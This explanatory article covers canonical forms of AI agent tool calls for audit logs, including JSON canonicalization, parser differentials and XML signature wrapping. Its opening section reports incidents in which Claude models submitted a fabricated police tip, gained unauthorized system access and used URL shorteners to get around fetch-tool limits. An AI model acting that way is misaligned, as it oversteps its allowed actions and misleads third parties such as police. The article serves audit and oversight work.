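# Canonical representations of agent actions for trustworthy audit trails

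## How an agent's action becomes a record

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as by sending email, editing files, filling in web forms or running commands. An audit trail is a record of what the agent did and who allowed it. An action changes form several times between the model's choice and the audit trail, because each program along the way records it differently. A canonical representation is a single agreed form that stands for all forms with the same meaning, so that people with separate copies can check that they have the same action. Engineers worked on such forms for signed documents and web addresses long before agents existed, and they learned much from failures.

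### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by the AI company Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model had seen nothing, but it wrote that it might have information on a case and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had the model making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The department called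 the delay "unacceptable".

The case is one of a larger set of actions that Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, sorts into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using URL-shortening services to get around limits in the model's fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The trade journalist Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, noted that the company did not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it had reviewed.

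The false tip left two records, the transcript of the model's run at Anthropic and the submission on the police website. For 81 days, nobody had reason to compare them. The wording of the tip gave the police no sign that a program had written it, and they knew nothing until Anthropic contacted them. They then found the entry in the site's tip records, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported.

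Anthropic had the transcripts but at first missed a serious incident recorded in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four earlier and more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three of them. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the fourth case, from January 2026, was not discovered until August. Anthropic then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further case as severe.

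People outside the company could do none of this. In a letter of September 2 to Anthropic's chief executive, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that the company had not released the logs he had asked for. Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the first three incidents. He called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate while you withhold the logs". His complaint is fair, but releasing the logs would settle less than he implies, because readers would still need to know that the logs were original and unedited, and that the entries matched what the models did.

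### One email from request to log

Suppose a user asks an office agent to email the quarterly report to one colleague, Dana. The model answers with text that contains a sentence for the user, such as "I'll send Dana the report now", and a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with given arguments. Tool calls usually come in JSON, a text format that writes data as labelled values inside braces.

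Vendors lay out their models' tool calls differently, so an adapter, a piece of code that translates a call from one system's format into another's, rewrites the request for the program that will receive it. Often the target format is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of its software kits at more than 400 million a month. In the layout of a sample request in Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update*, a vendor's guide to the current version, the email becomes:

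```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "send_email",
   "arguments": {"to": "dana@example.com",
                 "subject": "Quarterly report",
                 "attachment": "q3-report.pdf"}}}
```

A real request also carries a metadata field with the protocol version and some details of the client program. It omits the friendly sentence to the user and the user's original wording. The web-agent company TinyFish observes that a call of this kind is essentially a name, some arguments and a result. Anything that might help settle a later dispute has to go into the arguments or into optional metadata, whose meaning the protocol does not standardize.

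The message then goes to the guard, the component that decides whether a tool call may run. The guard reads that the tool is `send_email`, that there is one recipient, and that the address ends in `example.com`. A simple rule might allow mail to company addresses and hold everything else. Other guards are models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to break out of a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. At this stage, the email is represented by a few values in a program's memory, along with the guard's decision.

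If the verdict is "ask a person", the application shows the email to an approver on a screen. The Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but leaves the screen's design to the application's developer. AG-UI's *tool calls*, part of a draft standard for linking agents to the applications people use, describes the typical view as a card that names the tool and fills in the arguments as they arrive. For the email, the card might read "Send 'Quarterly report' to Dana, 1 attachment", above two buttons. Many applications would show the name from the address book instead of the full address, so the approver relies on the application to have matched the name to the right address.

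After approval the executor, the component that carries out the tool call, opens the file, builds a message in the format that mail servers use, and hands it over:

```
From: reports@example.com
To: dana@example.com
Subject: Quarterly report
Date: Tue, 03 Nov 2026 14:02:11 +0000
```

The PDF follows these lines, encoded as a long block of letters and digits. The message includes information that was not in the call, such as the sender's address and the full text of the report, which the call identified only by filename. The user wanted a message to arrive in Dana's mailbox. This change in the world is the action's effect, and even a correct executor cannot guarantee it, since a mail server can accept a message and return it as undeliverable an hour later.

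Last, some component writes a log entry:

```json
{"time": "2026-11-03T14:02:11Z", "tool": "send_email",
 "to": "dana@example.com", "decision": "allowed",
 "approved_by": "m.okafor", "result": "accepted"}
```

The log's designer chooses these fields. MCP recommends that client programs log tool use for audit purposes, but TinyFish notes that this is a recommendation to client developers, not a field in the protocol. The entry above, as is typical, combines several forms of the action in one line. A reader cannot tell whether the address under `to` came from the model's call, the guard's interpretation of that call, or the message that was sent.

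In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) designed a logging system that records these forms separately. Each event has eight fields, five of which follow the email's path: the call the model proposed, the guard's verdict with the version of the policy in force, the approval with the prompt the person saw, the exact parameters sent for execution, and the outcome. The other three record the sources the agent consulted, the versions of the code that ran, and any other agent that delegated the task. They deliberately left out the model's reasoning because reasoning text varies between models, raises privacy concerns, and may be something the model's provider forbids customers to log.

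Separate fields also make a log easier to search. On synthetic workloads, searching by field for guard decisions returned only correct entries, while a plain text search had a precision of 0.013, or about one correct result in 77.

### Parsing, serialization, digests and signatures

Parsing and serialization happen at nearly every step. Parsing turns a sequence of bytes into data a program can use, such as a tool's name and a list of arguments. Serialization does the reverse, turning data into bytes so that it can be sent or stored. The adapter serializes the call, the guard parses it, and the component that writes the log serializes it again, perhaps with a different software library.

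A program can serialize the same data in more than one way. JSON permits spaces between its elements, so `{"to":"dana@example.com"}` and `{"to": "dana@example.com"}` parse to the same data, although the second is one byte longer. The extra byte makes no difference to a mail program, but it matters when someone wants to prove that two records are the same, because the usual tools for that work on bytes.

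The basic tool is the digest, the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, which serves as a fingerprint of some bytes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 hexadecimal characters whether the input is one word or a whole film. The digest of `hello world` begins `b94d27b9`. Without the space, the digest begins `936a185c`, and the remaining characters differ just as much. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so if a digest stored last year still matches the file, the file has not changed.

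For the same reason, the two spellings of Dana's address produce unrelated digests. An auditor who compared the guard's digest of the call with the log's digest could find a mismatch and open an investigation because of a single space. Canonicalization, the procedure that turns any representation into its canonical form, prevents this kind of false alarm. Both sides rewrite the data by the same rules before computing the digest. For JSON, these rules cover details such as spacing and the order of labels. For this step, Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder uses a fixed variant of CBOR rather than JSON. CBOR is a compact binary format, and the variant's rules set the order of labels and the encoding of numbers.

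A signature is a value that shows that the holder of a particular key signed particular bytes. The signer makes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Signers commonly sign a record's short digest instead of the record itself. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) proposes that researchers submit signed records of their computations. It writes the signature as $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(\mathrm{Hash}(R))$, where $R$ is the record. If anyone changes a single character of $R$, the digest changes and the check fails.

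### Three questions about a record

With these tools, an outsider can ask who wrote a record, whether anyone has altered it since, and whether it describes what happened. Each question needs different evidence, but people tend to treat them as one when they call a log "trustworthy".

A signature ties a record only to whoever could use the private key at the time. Keita and Homan require that an independent service hold the key, because an author who held it could sign any result. Similarly, if an agent's own process can reach the key that signs the log, the signature establishes only that something on that machine wrote the entry. The approver's name in the email log, `m.okafor`, is even weaker evidence because it is a plain string that any program with permission to write to the log could have put there. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that in live use the approval field carry a signature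 or token that binds the approver to the specific action.

Cryptography is best at detecting alteration. A signature exposes any change to a single record. A hash chain, which is a log where each entry contains the digest of the previous one, also reveals whether someone has removed entries from the middle or reordered them.

Whether the record describes what happened is beyond both tools, and Keita and Homan's own guarantee makes the reason plain. Suppose an attacker presents a record $R^*$ with a signature $\sigma^*$. Their requirement is

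$$\Pr[\mathrm{Verify}(R^*, \sigma^*) = 1 \ \text{and}\ R^* \neq R] \leq \varepsilon_{\mathrm{sig}} + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{hash}}$$

The two terms on the right are the chance of forging a signature and the chance of finding two records with the same digest. Both are practically zero, so a record that passes the check is almost certainly $R$, the record that the observing program wrote. The inequality does not limit how far $R$ can differ from what actually happened. Their list of threats includes a compromised operating system that feeds the observer false readings. Those readings would go into $R$, and the signature on them would be valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept a similar limit. Once an attacker controls the machine that runs the agent, their recorder can protect older entries but cannot guarantee that new ones are true. It also does not guarantee that every event reaches it.

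A log can be wrong even without an attacker. If the component that writes the email log copies the recipient from the model's call, and a bug in the executor sends the message to someone else, the log will contain a signed, unaltered entry that lists `dana@example.com` as the recipient. To catch the error, an auditor needs a record made later in the process, ideally one that the agent's operator did not write. In Philadelphia, the website's tip records served this purpose, and for the email, the log of Dana's mail server would.

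## Canonical JSON: giving equal data equal bytes

To make digests from different programs comparable, a canonicalization procedure has to meet two requirements. Representations that mean the same thing must give the same bytes, and representations that mean different things must give different bytes. If $c$ is the procedure and $x \sim y$ stands for "$x$ and $y$ mean the same", both requirements fit in one line:

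$$c(x) = c(y) \iff x \sim y$$

A canonical form must give equal data equal bytes and different data different bytes. The difficulty is in doing both at once, because each is trivial alone. A procedure that returned an empty string for every input would do the first, and one that returned its input unchanged would do the second.

Suppose a procedure strips the spaces from a tool call but leaves the keys, the labels on the values, in whatever order it found them. It can then produce two results for one set of arguments:

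```json
{"to":"dana@example.com","subject":"Quarterly report"}
{"subject":"Quarterly report","to":"dana@example.com"}
```

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard for JSON, defines an object (a group of labelled values in braces) as an unordered collection, so both lines hold the same data. But their digests differ, so a program checking a signature would reject a legitimate action.

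The opposite failure, in which different data produces equal bytes, is harder to notice. If a logger joins a record's fields end to end before computing a digest, the pairs ("ab", "c") and ("a", "bc") both become `abc`. They then share a digest, and a signature made for one pair is valid for the other. Writing each field's length in front of it prevents this, because the pairs become `2:ab1:c` and `1:a2:bc`. JSON marks the boundaries with quotation marks and commas, which works as long as every program keeps them. An agent's adapter can bring the ambiguity back if it flattens a list of arguments into one line of text.

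### The JSON Canonicalization Scheme

The best-known procedure for JSON is the *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, which Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman published in June 2020 as RFC 8785. RFCs are the numbered documents in which internet engineers publish specifications. JCS has a lower status than Bray's standard, RFC 8259, because it is informational and not on the standards track. Its main design decision was to reuse JavaScript's rules for writing out text and numbers, since web browsers and the server platform Node.js already implement them.

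JCS accepts only I-JSON, a restricted form of JSON. I-JSON requires that no object contain the same key twice, that all text be valid Unicode, and that every number fit the 64-bit double-precision floating-point format.

The canonicalizer leaves out all whitespace between elements. Spaces inside a string stay, because they are part of the data.

Strings need more care, since JSON allows several ways to write the same character. A sender may write the digit 3 as `\u0033` and a slash as `\/`. JCS writes nearly every character as itself, so `"Q\u0033 report"` becomes `"Q3 report"`. It escapes only quotation marks, backslashes and control characters. Quotation marks and backslashes get a backslash in front. Among control characters, a line break becomes `\n`, a few others have similar short forms, and the rest become `\u` codes with lowercase letters.

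For numbers, the canonicalizer converts the value to double precision and writes it by JavaScript's rule, which uses the fewest digits that still identify the stored value. Rundgren and colleagues considered the algorithm too complex to print, and they refer implementers to existing code, such as Google's V8 JavaScript engine. Their sample includes these conversions:

| Number as received | Canonical form |
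|---|---|
| `4.50` | `4.5` |
| `2e-3` | `0.002` |
| `1E30` | `1e+30` |
| `333333333.33333329` | `333333333.3333333` |

In the bottom row the number itself has changed slightly, because double precision has no room for all the digits received.

Next the canonicalizer sorts the keys of every object, including nested objects. It never reorders a list, because list order is part of the data in JSON. The sort compares keys by their UTF-16 codes. UTF-16 encodes most characters as one 16-bit number and the rest, including emoji, as a pair of numbers called surrogates. Any sensible sort gives the same result for keys in plain English letters, but results can differ for other keys. For example, the grinning-face emoji has a higher Unicode number than a certain Hebrew letter, but its first surrogate is lower than that letter's code, so JCS puts the emoji first. Rundgren and colleagues chose UTF-16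 because JavaScript, Java and .NET store text that way.

The last step encodes the result as UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on the internet, which uses one byte for an unaccented English letter and three for the euro sign. A digest or signature then covers the encoded bytes.

The email to Dana makes a short exercise. At the top level the request has the keys `jsonrpc`, `id`, `method` and `params`, and sorting puts `id` first. Inside `params`, `arguments` moves ahead of `name`. Inside `arguments`, the order becomes `attachment`, `subject`, `to`. The number 7 is already in its shortest form, and no string contains anything that needs a backslash. With the spaces and line breaks gone, the result is a single line of 173 bytes, shown here with one break to fit the page:

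```json
{"id":7,"jsonrpc":"2.0","method":"tools/call","params":{"arguments":
{"attachment":"q3-report.pdf","subject":"Quarterly report","to":"dana@example.com"},"name":"send_email"}}
```

A program that wrote the id as `7.0`, escaped the slash as `\/` or put the subject first would produce the same 173 bytes. Sending the same email as request number 8 would produce different bytes, because the id is part of the data. Reversing the order of two recipients would also change the canonical bytes, even though the email would reach the same mailboxes. JCS only ensures that equal JSON data produces equal bytes, so the designer of the record has to decide which differences in the data matter to the action.

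To sign an object, the signer canonicalizes it, signs the result, and adds the signature to the original object as a separate property. The verifier parses the object, removes the signature property, canonicalizes what remains, and checks the signature against the result. The signed object is still ordinary JSON, so people can read it in a log. Programs can also reformat it without breaking the signature.

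Dates can still cause equal data to produce different bytes. Some parsers convert dates to the programming language's own date type. When the program writes the data out again, the `2026-11-03T14:02:11Z` in the email's log entry can become `2026-11-03T14:02:11.000Z`, which is the same moment in a different string. Rundgren and colleagues therefore require programs to keep such values as plain strings for canonicalization and to convert them separately. They do not prescribe a single way to write dates, so designers of particular records have to add such rules themselves, as Hopley (2026) does in a draft format for agents' payment receipts.

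### Repeated keys

JSON's standard does not settle what an object means when it contains the same key twice. Bray writes that the names, or keys, within an object "SHOULD be unique", which in standards language permits exceptions for good reason. He says software handles repeated keys unpredictably, with many programs reporting only the last value, some reporting an error, and some reporting every pair. Most parsers keep the last value, but *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025), a guide by the security firm Trail of Bits, cites tests by another firm, Bishop Fox, in which 7 of 49 parsers kept the first.

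An agent system can easily contain both kinds of parser, since its guard and executor may come from different vendors and be written in different languages. The guard might then approve one recipient while the executor mails another, even though both read the same bytes. Security researchers call this a parser differential.

The people who maintain JSON knew that repeated keys were a problem but thought it was too late to ban them. Crockford (2013), who wrote the first RFC on JSON, told a discussion among JavaScript's designers in *JSON Duplicate Keys* that in a perfect world "we would change the SHOULD to MUST, but we can't". As a compromise, he proposed that a parser should reject repeated keys and, failing that, must take the last value. Bray's 2017 text does not include this rule. In October 2025 a reader reported that even the "SHOULD" contradicted a parallel JSON standard, ECMA-404,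 which puts no such restriction on names. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* records that Andy Newton rejected the report a day later, so the wording stands.

JCS prohibits repeated keys, but the canonicalizer often cannot enforce this. It usually works on data that an ordinary parser has already read, and if that parser silently kept only one of two values, the canonicalizer cannot detect the repetition. Rundgren and colleagues present it as an advantage that parsers need no changes. They also require applications to verify that incoming data is I-JSON before acting on it, and checking for repeated keys requires a parser that reports them.

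The harm a lenient parser does depends on which parser's output is used to compute the digest. If the guard and the executor parse the same message differently and each canonicalizes its own parser's output, their digests differ and comparing them exposes the disagreement. But if the executor checks the signature with one parser and takes its instructions from another, the check succeeds and the disagreement stays hidden.

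The lasting fix is to make parsers strict, and some programming languages are moving that way. Go's original JSON package accepts repeated names. *A new experimental Go API for JSON* (2025) lists this among the package's flaws and observes that decoders have generally become stricter, to reduce the chance that two programs read the same input differently. According to Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide*, the new version reports repeated names as an error. Bray favours strictness too. In arguing for the change, Go developers noted that he recommends that programs follow I-JSON, whose specification he also edited. However, the old package will remain in use for years, and a guard's author seldom controls which parser the executor uses.

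### Large numbers and minus zero

JSON sets no limit on the size of a number, but double precision stores only 53 significant binary digits. That is enough to give every whole number up to $2^{53}$, or 9007199254740992, its own value. Between $2^{53}$ and $2^{54}$, it can hold only even numbers. 9007199254740993 falls exactly between two of them, and the standard rounding rule rounds it down to 9007199254740992.

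Suppose an agent asks to delete database record 9007199254740993. A guard written in JavaScript rounds the number when it parses the call, so its canonical form and digest refer to record 9007199254740992. An executor written in Python keeps every digit of a whole number, so it deletes record 9007199254740993. The guard would produce the same canonical bytes and digest for a call naming either record.

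Bray advises keeping whole numbers between $-(2^{53}-1)$ and $2^{53}-1$, where programs agree on their exact values, and Rundgren and colleagues give the same range. It stops one short of $2^{53}$ because a reader who receives 9007199254740992 cannot tell whether the sender wrote that number or the next one up. Farther outside the range, the canonical digits may not equal the stored value. For example, JCS writes $2^{68}$, which is 295147905179352825856, as 295147905179352830000. A double-precision parser recovers $2^{68}$ from those digits, but an exact parser gets a different number.

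Rundgren and colleagues require senders to write numbers outside the range as strings, such as `"9007199254740993"`, which JCS preserves digit for digit. They also recommend strings for amounts of money, because binary floating point rounds most decimal fractions. A small drawback is that equal amounts can be different strings, such as `"26000.33"` and `"26000.330"`, so the application needs a rule for choosing one.

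This weakness follows from the decision to build on existing parsers. Rundgren and colleagues mention other canonical JSON projects that work directly on the text. Such a tool could keep every digit, but it would require major changes to how programs parse JSON, which they saw as a likely obstacle to adoption. The Agent Flight Recorder, the logging system described earlier, avoids the problem for whole numbers of up to 64 bits by using CBOR, which stores them exactly.

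Zero causes a smaller collision. Double precision has separate values for 0 and −0, and a few calculations treat them differently, but JavaScript writes both as `0`. Under a verified erratum that Peter Patel-Schneider reported in May 2024, a JCS parser should stop with an error when it meets −0. The only other verified erratum for RFC 8785 corrects a section number.

### Text that looks the same

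Unicode can represent é as a single character (`c3 a9` in UTF-8) or as a plain e followed by a combining accent (`65 cc 81`). The two look identical on screen. A standard procedure called Unicode normalization converts one into the other, but JCS deliberately leaves it out, so every program in the chain must pass text on unchanged.

Keeping the two spellings distinct is sensible because many file systems treat them as the names of two different files. If the canonicalizer merged them, a signature for deleting one file would also cover deleting the other. But keeping them distinct can also cause false alarms. If one program along the way normalizes text and the next does not, the same file name gets two digests even though nobody tampered with anything.

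Normalization would not help with characters that only look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letters a. Unicode treats them as different characters, so their bytes and digests correctly differ. The digest does not protect a person who approves an address by looking at it.

Strings can also contain invalid Unicode. Bray describes libraries that shorten a string without checking where they cut and leave half of a surrogate pair at the end. Software that receives such a string behaves unpredictably, and some programs crash. A logger that trims long arguments could produce one by accident. JCS requires the canonicalizer to stop with an error when it finds one. Go's original JSON package silently substitutes a replacement character for invalid UTF-8, which is riskier because different damaged inputs can end up as the same string. The new version treats invalid UTF-8 as an error.

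### Signing the exact bytes

All these rules are needed because the verifier rebuilds the signed bytes from parsed data. A simpler method is to sign the bytes as sent and have the verifier check those same bytes. The verifier then can't recognize equal data that is written differently, but it never mistakes one input for another.

Rundgren and colleagues describe JSON Web Signature (JWS), a widely used format, as the main alternative to canonicalization. The sender converts the data to base64url, which writes any bytes using only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, and signs the converted text. Programs that reformat JSON leave that text unchanged because they treat it as a single string. However, people cannot read it. For example, `{"to":"dana@example.com"}` becomes a string that begins `eyJ0byI6ImRhbmFA`.

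A newer design is DSSE, short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope. It signs a type label along with the data, so that nobody can pass off a signed document of one kind as another. Before signing, the program joins the label and the data and writes the length of each in front, which is the same repair that keeps ("ab", "c") apart from ("a", "bc"). If the adapter sent the email call as the 173 bytes above, the signed text would begin:

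```
DSSEv1 37 application/vnd.example.toolcall+json 173 {"id":7,"jsonrpc":"2.0",
```

Here 37 is the length of the label. The data could also be a PDF or a line of plain text, because DSSE does not interpret it. The verifier checks the signature before parsing the data.

The main argument against canonicalization is that a program must parse data from an unknown sender before it can verify the signature, which exposes any flaw in the parser to anyone who can send a message. If the signature covers the exact bytes instead, a stranger's message fails the signature check before it reaches the JSON parser, although the program still has to unpack the envelope around the message.

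The Update Framework (TUF), a system for protecting software updates, signed metadata in an older "Canonical JSON" format unrelated to JCS. The mailing-list post *RFC on the use of Canonical JSON in TUF*, written while JCS was still a draft, collected complaints about the format: its output was not valid JSON, so standard parsers could not read it; a Go and a Python implementation canonicalized differently and produced incompatible metadata; and every implementer had to trust a JSON parser with unverified input. In *Proposal of TAP-17 & Updates to POUF-1*, Yelgundhalli (2021), together with Marina Moore, then proposed moving TUF's reference implementation to DSSE. The first advantage listed was that data could be verified without being parsed first.

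JCS answers some of these complaints. Its output is valid JSON, and it comes with test data for checking implementations. Rundgren and colleagues also argue that it should avoid the problems of XML signatures, whose canonicalization rules are far more complex. But the parser still has to handle unverified input, however good the canonicalization rules are.

Exact-byte signing has had bugs too. GitLab's *@sigstore/core has DSSE payloadType type-binding failure* (2026) describes a flaw in a JavaScript library from Sigstore, a project for signing software. The library converted the type label to bytes using an encoding that supports only 256 distinct characters and truncates any others to fit, so two different labels could produce the same bytes. Someone could replace one such label with the other after signing, and the signature would still pass. DSSE's definition calls for UTF-8, which encodes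 every character differently. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48758* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, rates the flaw as medium severity and lists version 3.2.1 as the fix. Even a scheme designed to avoid canonicalization has to convert some text to bytes, and it must convert different text to different bytes.

The case for canonicalization is stronger when data changes form in transit or storage. A contributor to the IETF mailing-list thread *Plain text JSON digital signatures* pointed out that signed data could travel as CBOR or YAML and still verify, provided the decoded data stayed within I-JSON. PostgreSQL's `jsonb` column type discards the original spacing and key order, so a signature over the exact bytes can't be verified unless the application stores those bytes separately. In an agent system, each component may keep only its own parsed copy of a tool call. An auditor can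 still compare those copies by canonical digest, whereas comparing exact bytes would require every component to have saved the original.

Exact bytes are safer for a signature that someone checks on arrival, while a canonical digest is more useful for comparing copies later. A recorder can store both, though this takes some extra disk space.

Neither method ensures that two programs interpret the same bytes the same way. A valid DSSE signature on a tool call with a repeated key proves that the signer signed those bytes, but the guard and the executor can still read different recipients from them. in-toto, a framework that records and signs each step in building a piece of software, has an open issue titled "JSON parsing differences can make the same signature verify for different payloads". The issue came from a three-week code audit by the security firm X41 D-Sec in February 2023. in-toto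 labels it informational, and *Security Audit '23* (2023) classes the audit's informational findings as not relevant to the framework's security. That may be fair for build records, which a small set of known tools reads, but the issue would matter more in agent systems, which mix parsers from many vendors.

One precaution is to parse the data strictly and only once, after verification, and pass the result to every component that needs it. DSSE similarly requires that the application receive the exact bytes that were verified and not extract them from the envelope again. XML signatures provide an example of what happens when software breaks that rule.

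The two methods can be combined. Since canonical JSON is valid JSON, Rundgren and colleagues note that a sender may transmit the canonical form directly. This allows a stricter check than JCS requires. The receiver verifies the signature on the exact bytes, parses them, canonicalizes the result and compares it with what arrived. If the parser dropped a repeated key, rounded a large number or turned −0 into 0, the rebuilt text no longer matches and the receiver can refuse the call. However, senders can't choose their own formatting, and the text is harder for people to read because everything is on one line and an address record lists the city before the person's name. The check also doesn't catch look-alike text. Two file names that differ only in how they encode an é are both valid and canonical, and an approver would see the same name on the screen.

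## XML signatures: when the verified text and the used text differ

Many business and government systems still exchange signed documents in XML, a text format older than JSON. The XML signature standard lets a signer sign only part of a document, so the receiving program has to work out which part was signed. Since 2005, researchers have repeatedly found programs that verify one part of a document and then act on another.

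### Canonical XML

An XML document is a tree of elements. An element begins with a tag such as `<email>`, ends with `</email>`, and may hold text or further elements. Its opening tag can also carry attributes, which are named values. These two elements mean the same:

```xml
<email to='dana@example.com'   subject="Quarterly report"/>
<email subject="Quarterly report" to="dana@example.com"></email>
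```

*Canonical XML 1.1* (Boyer and Marcy, 2007) describes every XML document as one of a set of logically equivalent documents that differ in physical form. Under the IETF's *Canonical XML Version 1.0*, the canonicalizer sorts the attributes, puts their values in double quotes, normalizes the whitespace inside tags, and writes each empty element as a start tag and an end tag. The second line above is the canonical form of both lines.

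XML canonicalization keeps whitespace in text, including the line breaks and indents between elements. Re-indenting a signed XML document therefore breaks its signature, whereas re-indenting a JSON record signed under JCS does not.

Namespaces are harder to canonicalize. They distinguish elements that share a name, such as one organization's `Subject` for the topic of an email and another's `Subject` for a person. A namespace is usually written like a web address, and a document declares a short prefix for it, as in `saml:Subject`. A declaration on an outer element applies to everything inside it, so the canonical form of an inner element can depend on text outside it. Canonical XML 1.1 exists partly because version 1.0 let a signed part inherit attributes from enclosing elements that it should not have, including another element's identifier.

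A variant called exclusive canonicalization leaves out any surrounding declarations that the signed element does not use. The element can then move to another document and its signature will still pass, which is convenient when several companies handle a document in turn but also helps attackers.

XML's rules guarantee only one of the two requirements on a canonical form, and with exceptions. According to W3C's *Canonical XML Version 2.0* (2012), documents with the same canonical form are logically equivalent apart from "a few unusual cases", but documents with different canonical forms may still be equivalent to a particular application. Version 2.0 was meant to reduce opportunities for attack and make it easier to determine what a signature covers. It never became a full standard, and Boyer, Marcy and colleagues published *Canonical XML Version 2.0* as an informative note in 2013.

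### How a verifier checks the signature

An XML signature covers data indirectly, through a digest. If a company kept approvals of agents' emails in XML, a signed approval might look like this, with the names of the algorithms left out:

```xml
<approval ID="a7">
  <to>dana@example.com</to>
  <Signature>
    <SignedInfo>
      <Reference URI="#a7"><DigestValue>...</DigestValue></Reference>
    </SignedInfo>
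    <SignatureValue>...</SignatureValue>
  </Signature>
</approval>
```

*XML Signature Syntax and Processing Version 1.1* (Bartel, Boyer and colleagues, 2013) sets out the procedure. The reference `#a7` identifies the element whose ID is `a7`. The signer removes the signature block from a copy of that element, because a signature cannot cover itself. The signer then canonicalizes what is left and stores its digest in `DigestValue`. Finally, the signer canonicalizes the `SignedInfo` block, which contains the digest, and signs the result.

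The verifier repeats both halves. Let $e$ be the element that the reference picks, without its signature block, $c$ the canonicalization procedure and $H$ the hash function. Let $I$ be the `SignedInfo` block, $d_I$ the digest inside it, and $\sigma$ the signature value. The document passes if

$$H(c(e)) = d_I \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Verify}(c(I), \sigma) = 1$$

The signature protects $I$, and the digest in $I$ protects $e$. This protection holds only if the program uses the same $I$ in both halves of the formula and the application then acts only on $e$. The formula does not include these conditions, and programs have violated both.

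The document also specifies how it should be verified, because `SignedInfo` names the canonicalization method and the other algorithms. Bartel and colleagues warn that a malicious canonicalization method could reduce `SignedInfo` to trivial data that always passes verification. A related flaw, CVE-2009-0217, arose because a field in the document set how many bits of an authentication code the verifier should compare. XML Signature 1.1 requires verifiers to reject any length below 80 bits or half the hash function's output, whichever is larger. A receiver is safest accepting only the algorithms on its own short list.

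### Signature wrapping

In a signature wrapping attack, an attacker takes a document with a genuine signature, moves the signed element to a place that the application ignores, and puts a forged element where the application will look. The verifier follows the signature's reference to the genuine element and reports success, and the application then acts on the forged one.

McIntosh and Austel (2005) first described the problem in *XML Signature Element Wrapping Attacks and Countermeasures*. They came across it when another working group asked them how best to sign one element of a message in SOAP, a format that web services use to exchange data. They observed that a program interprets an element by its name, attributes, content and position, but a typical signature protects all of these except the position. In their example, a paid stock-quote service could charge a customer for a quote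 that the customer never requested.

The basic fix is to require a signature on the element at the exact place where the application will look, not just on any element of that name. This does not protect optional elements. If someone moves an optional reply address to a place the application does not look, the receiver finds nothing at the expected place and treats the message as if it never had a reply address. McIntosh and Austel proposed that the signer refer to such an element by its full path through the document, so that moving it makes the digest check fail.

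In June 2005 McIntosh proposed adding a warning to WS-Security, the standard for protecting SOAP messages, that signatures which refer to elements by ID "do not protect the location of the element". Nadalin (2005) replied on the standard's mailing list to ask whether he wanted it as a new subsection of the security considerations. A warning could help only those who read it, and other researchers looked for a technical fix. One group proposed including a description of the message's structure in the message itself. Gajek, Liao and Schwenk constructed counterexamples to that scheme. They also explained that the underlying fault is that the signature covers parts of a document, but the verifier returns a single yes or no for the whole.

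### Eleven of fourteen SAML systems

The Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) is a standard for single sign-on. An employee logs in once at an identity provider, such as the employer's login service. The provider issues a signed XML statement about who the employee is, called an assertion. The employee's browser passes the assertion to each application, so the employee can alter it before it arrives.

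*On Breaking SAML* (Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues, 2012) reports an 18-month study of 14 SAML systems. Eleven had wrapping flaws, among them Salesforce, Shibboleth and an IBM security gateway. An attacker with a single signed assertion, even an expired one for the attacker's own account, could log in as anyone else. Encrypting the connection did not help, because the attacker could get an assertion by registering as a customer. Three systems, including two of the eleven, accepted unsigned assertions. Only Microsoft's SharePoint 2010 and the open-source SimpleSAMLphp resisted every test.

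Several sensible precautions failed. Three of the vulnerable systems used signatures that covered the whole message, but an attacker could wrap the whole message too. OpenSAML checked that the verified element and the element in use had the same ID and rejected duplicate IDs, but a bug in its XML library left some parts of a document out of the duplicate check. After the first report, Salesforce refused any message with more than one assertion. The researchers tested this repair by hand and found no way around it, but their automated tool found one months later.

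In every wrapping case, the verifier checked the signature correctly but passed only a true or false result to the code that reads assertions. That code then searched the document again by its own rules. Somorovsky and colleagues therefore define a successful attack by the assertion the application acts on, regardless of the verifier's result.

Their main remedy is for the verifier to pass the application only the parts of the document that it hashed. SimpleSAMLphp used a version of this. It copied each assertion into a separate tree, checked that the signature inside referred to that tree's root, verified the signature there, and read the user's details from the same copy.

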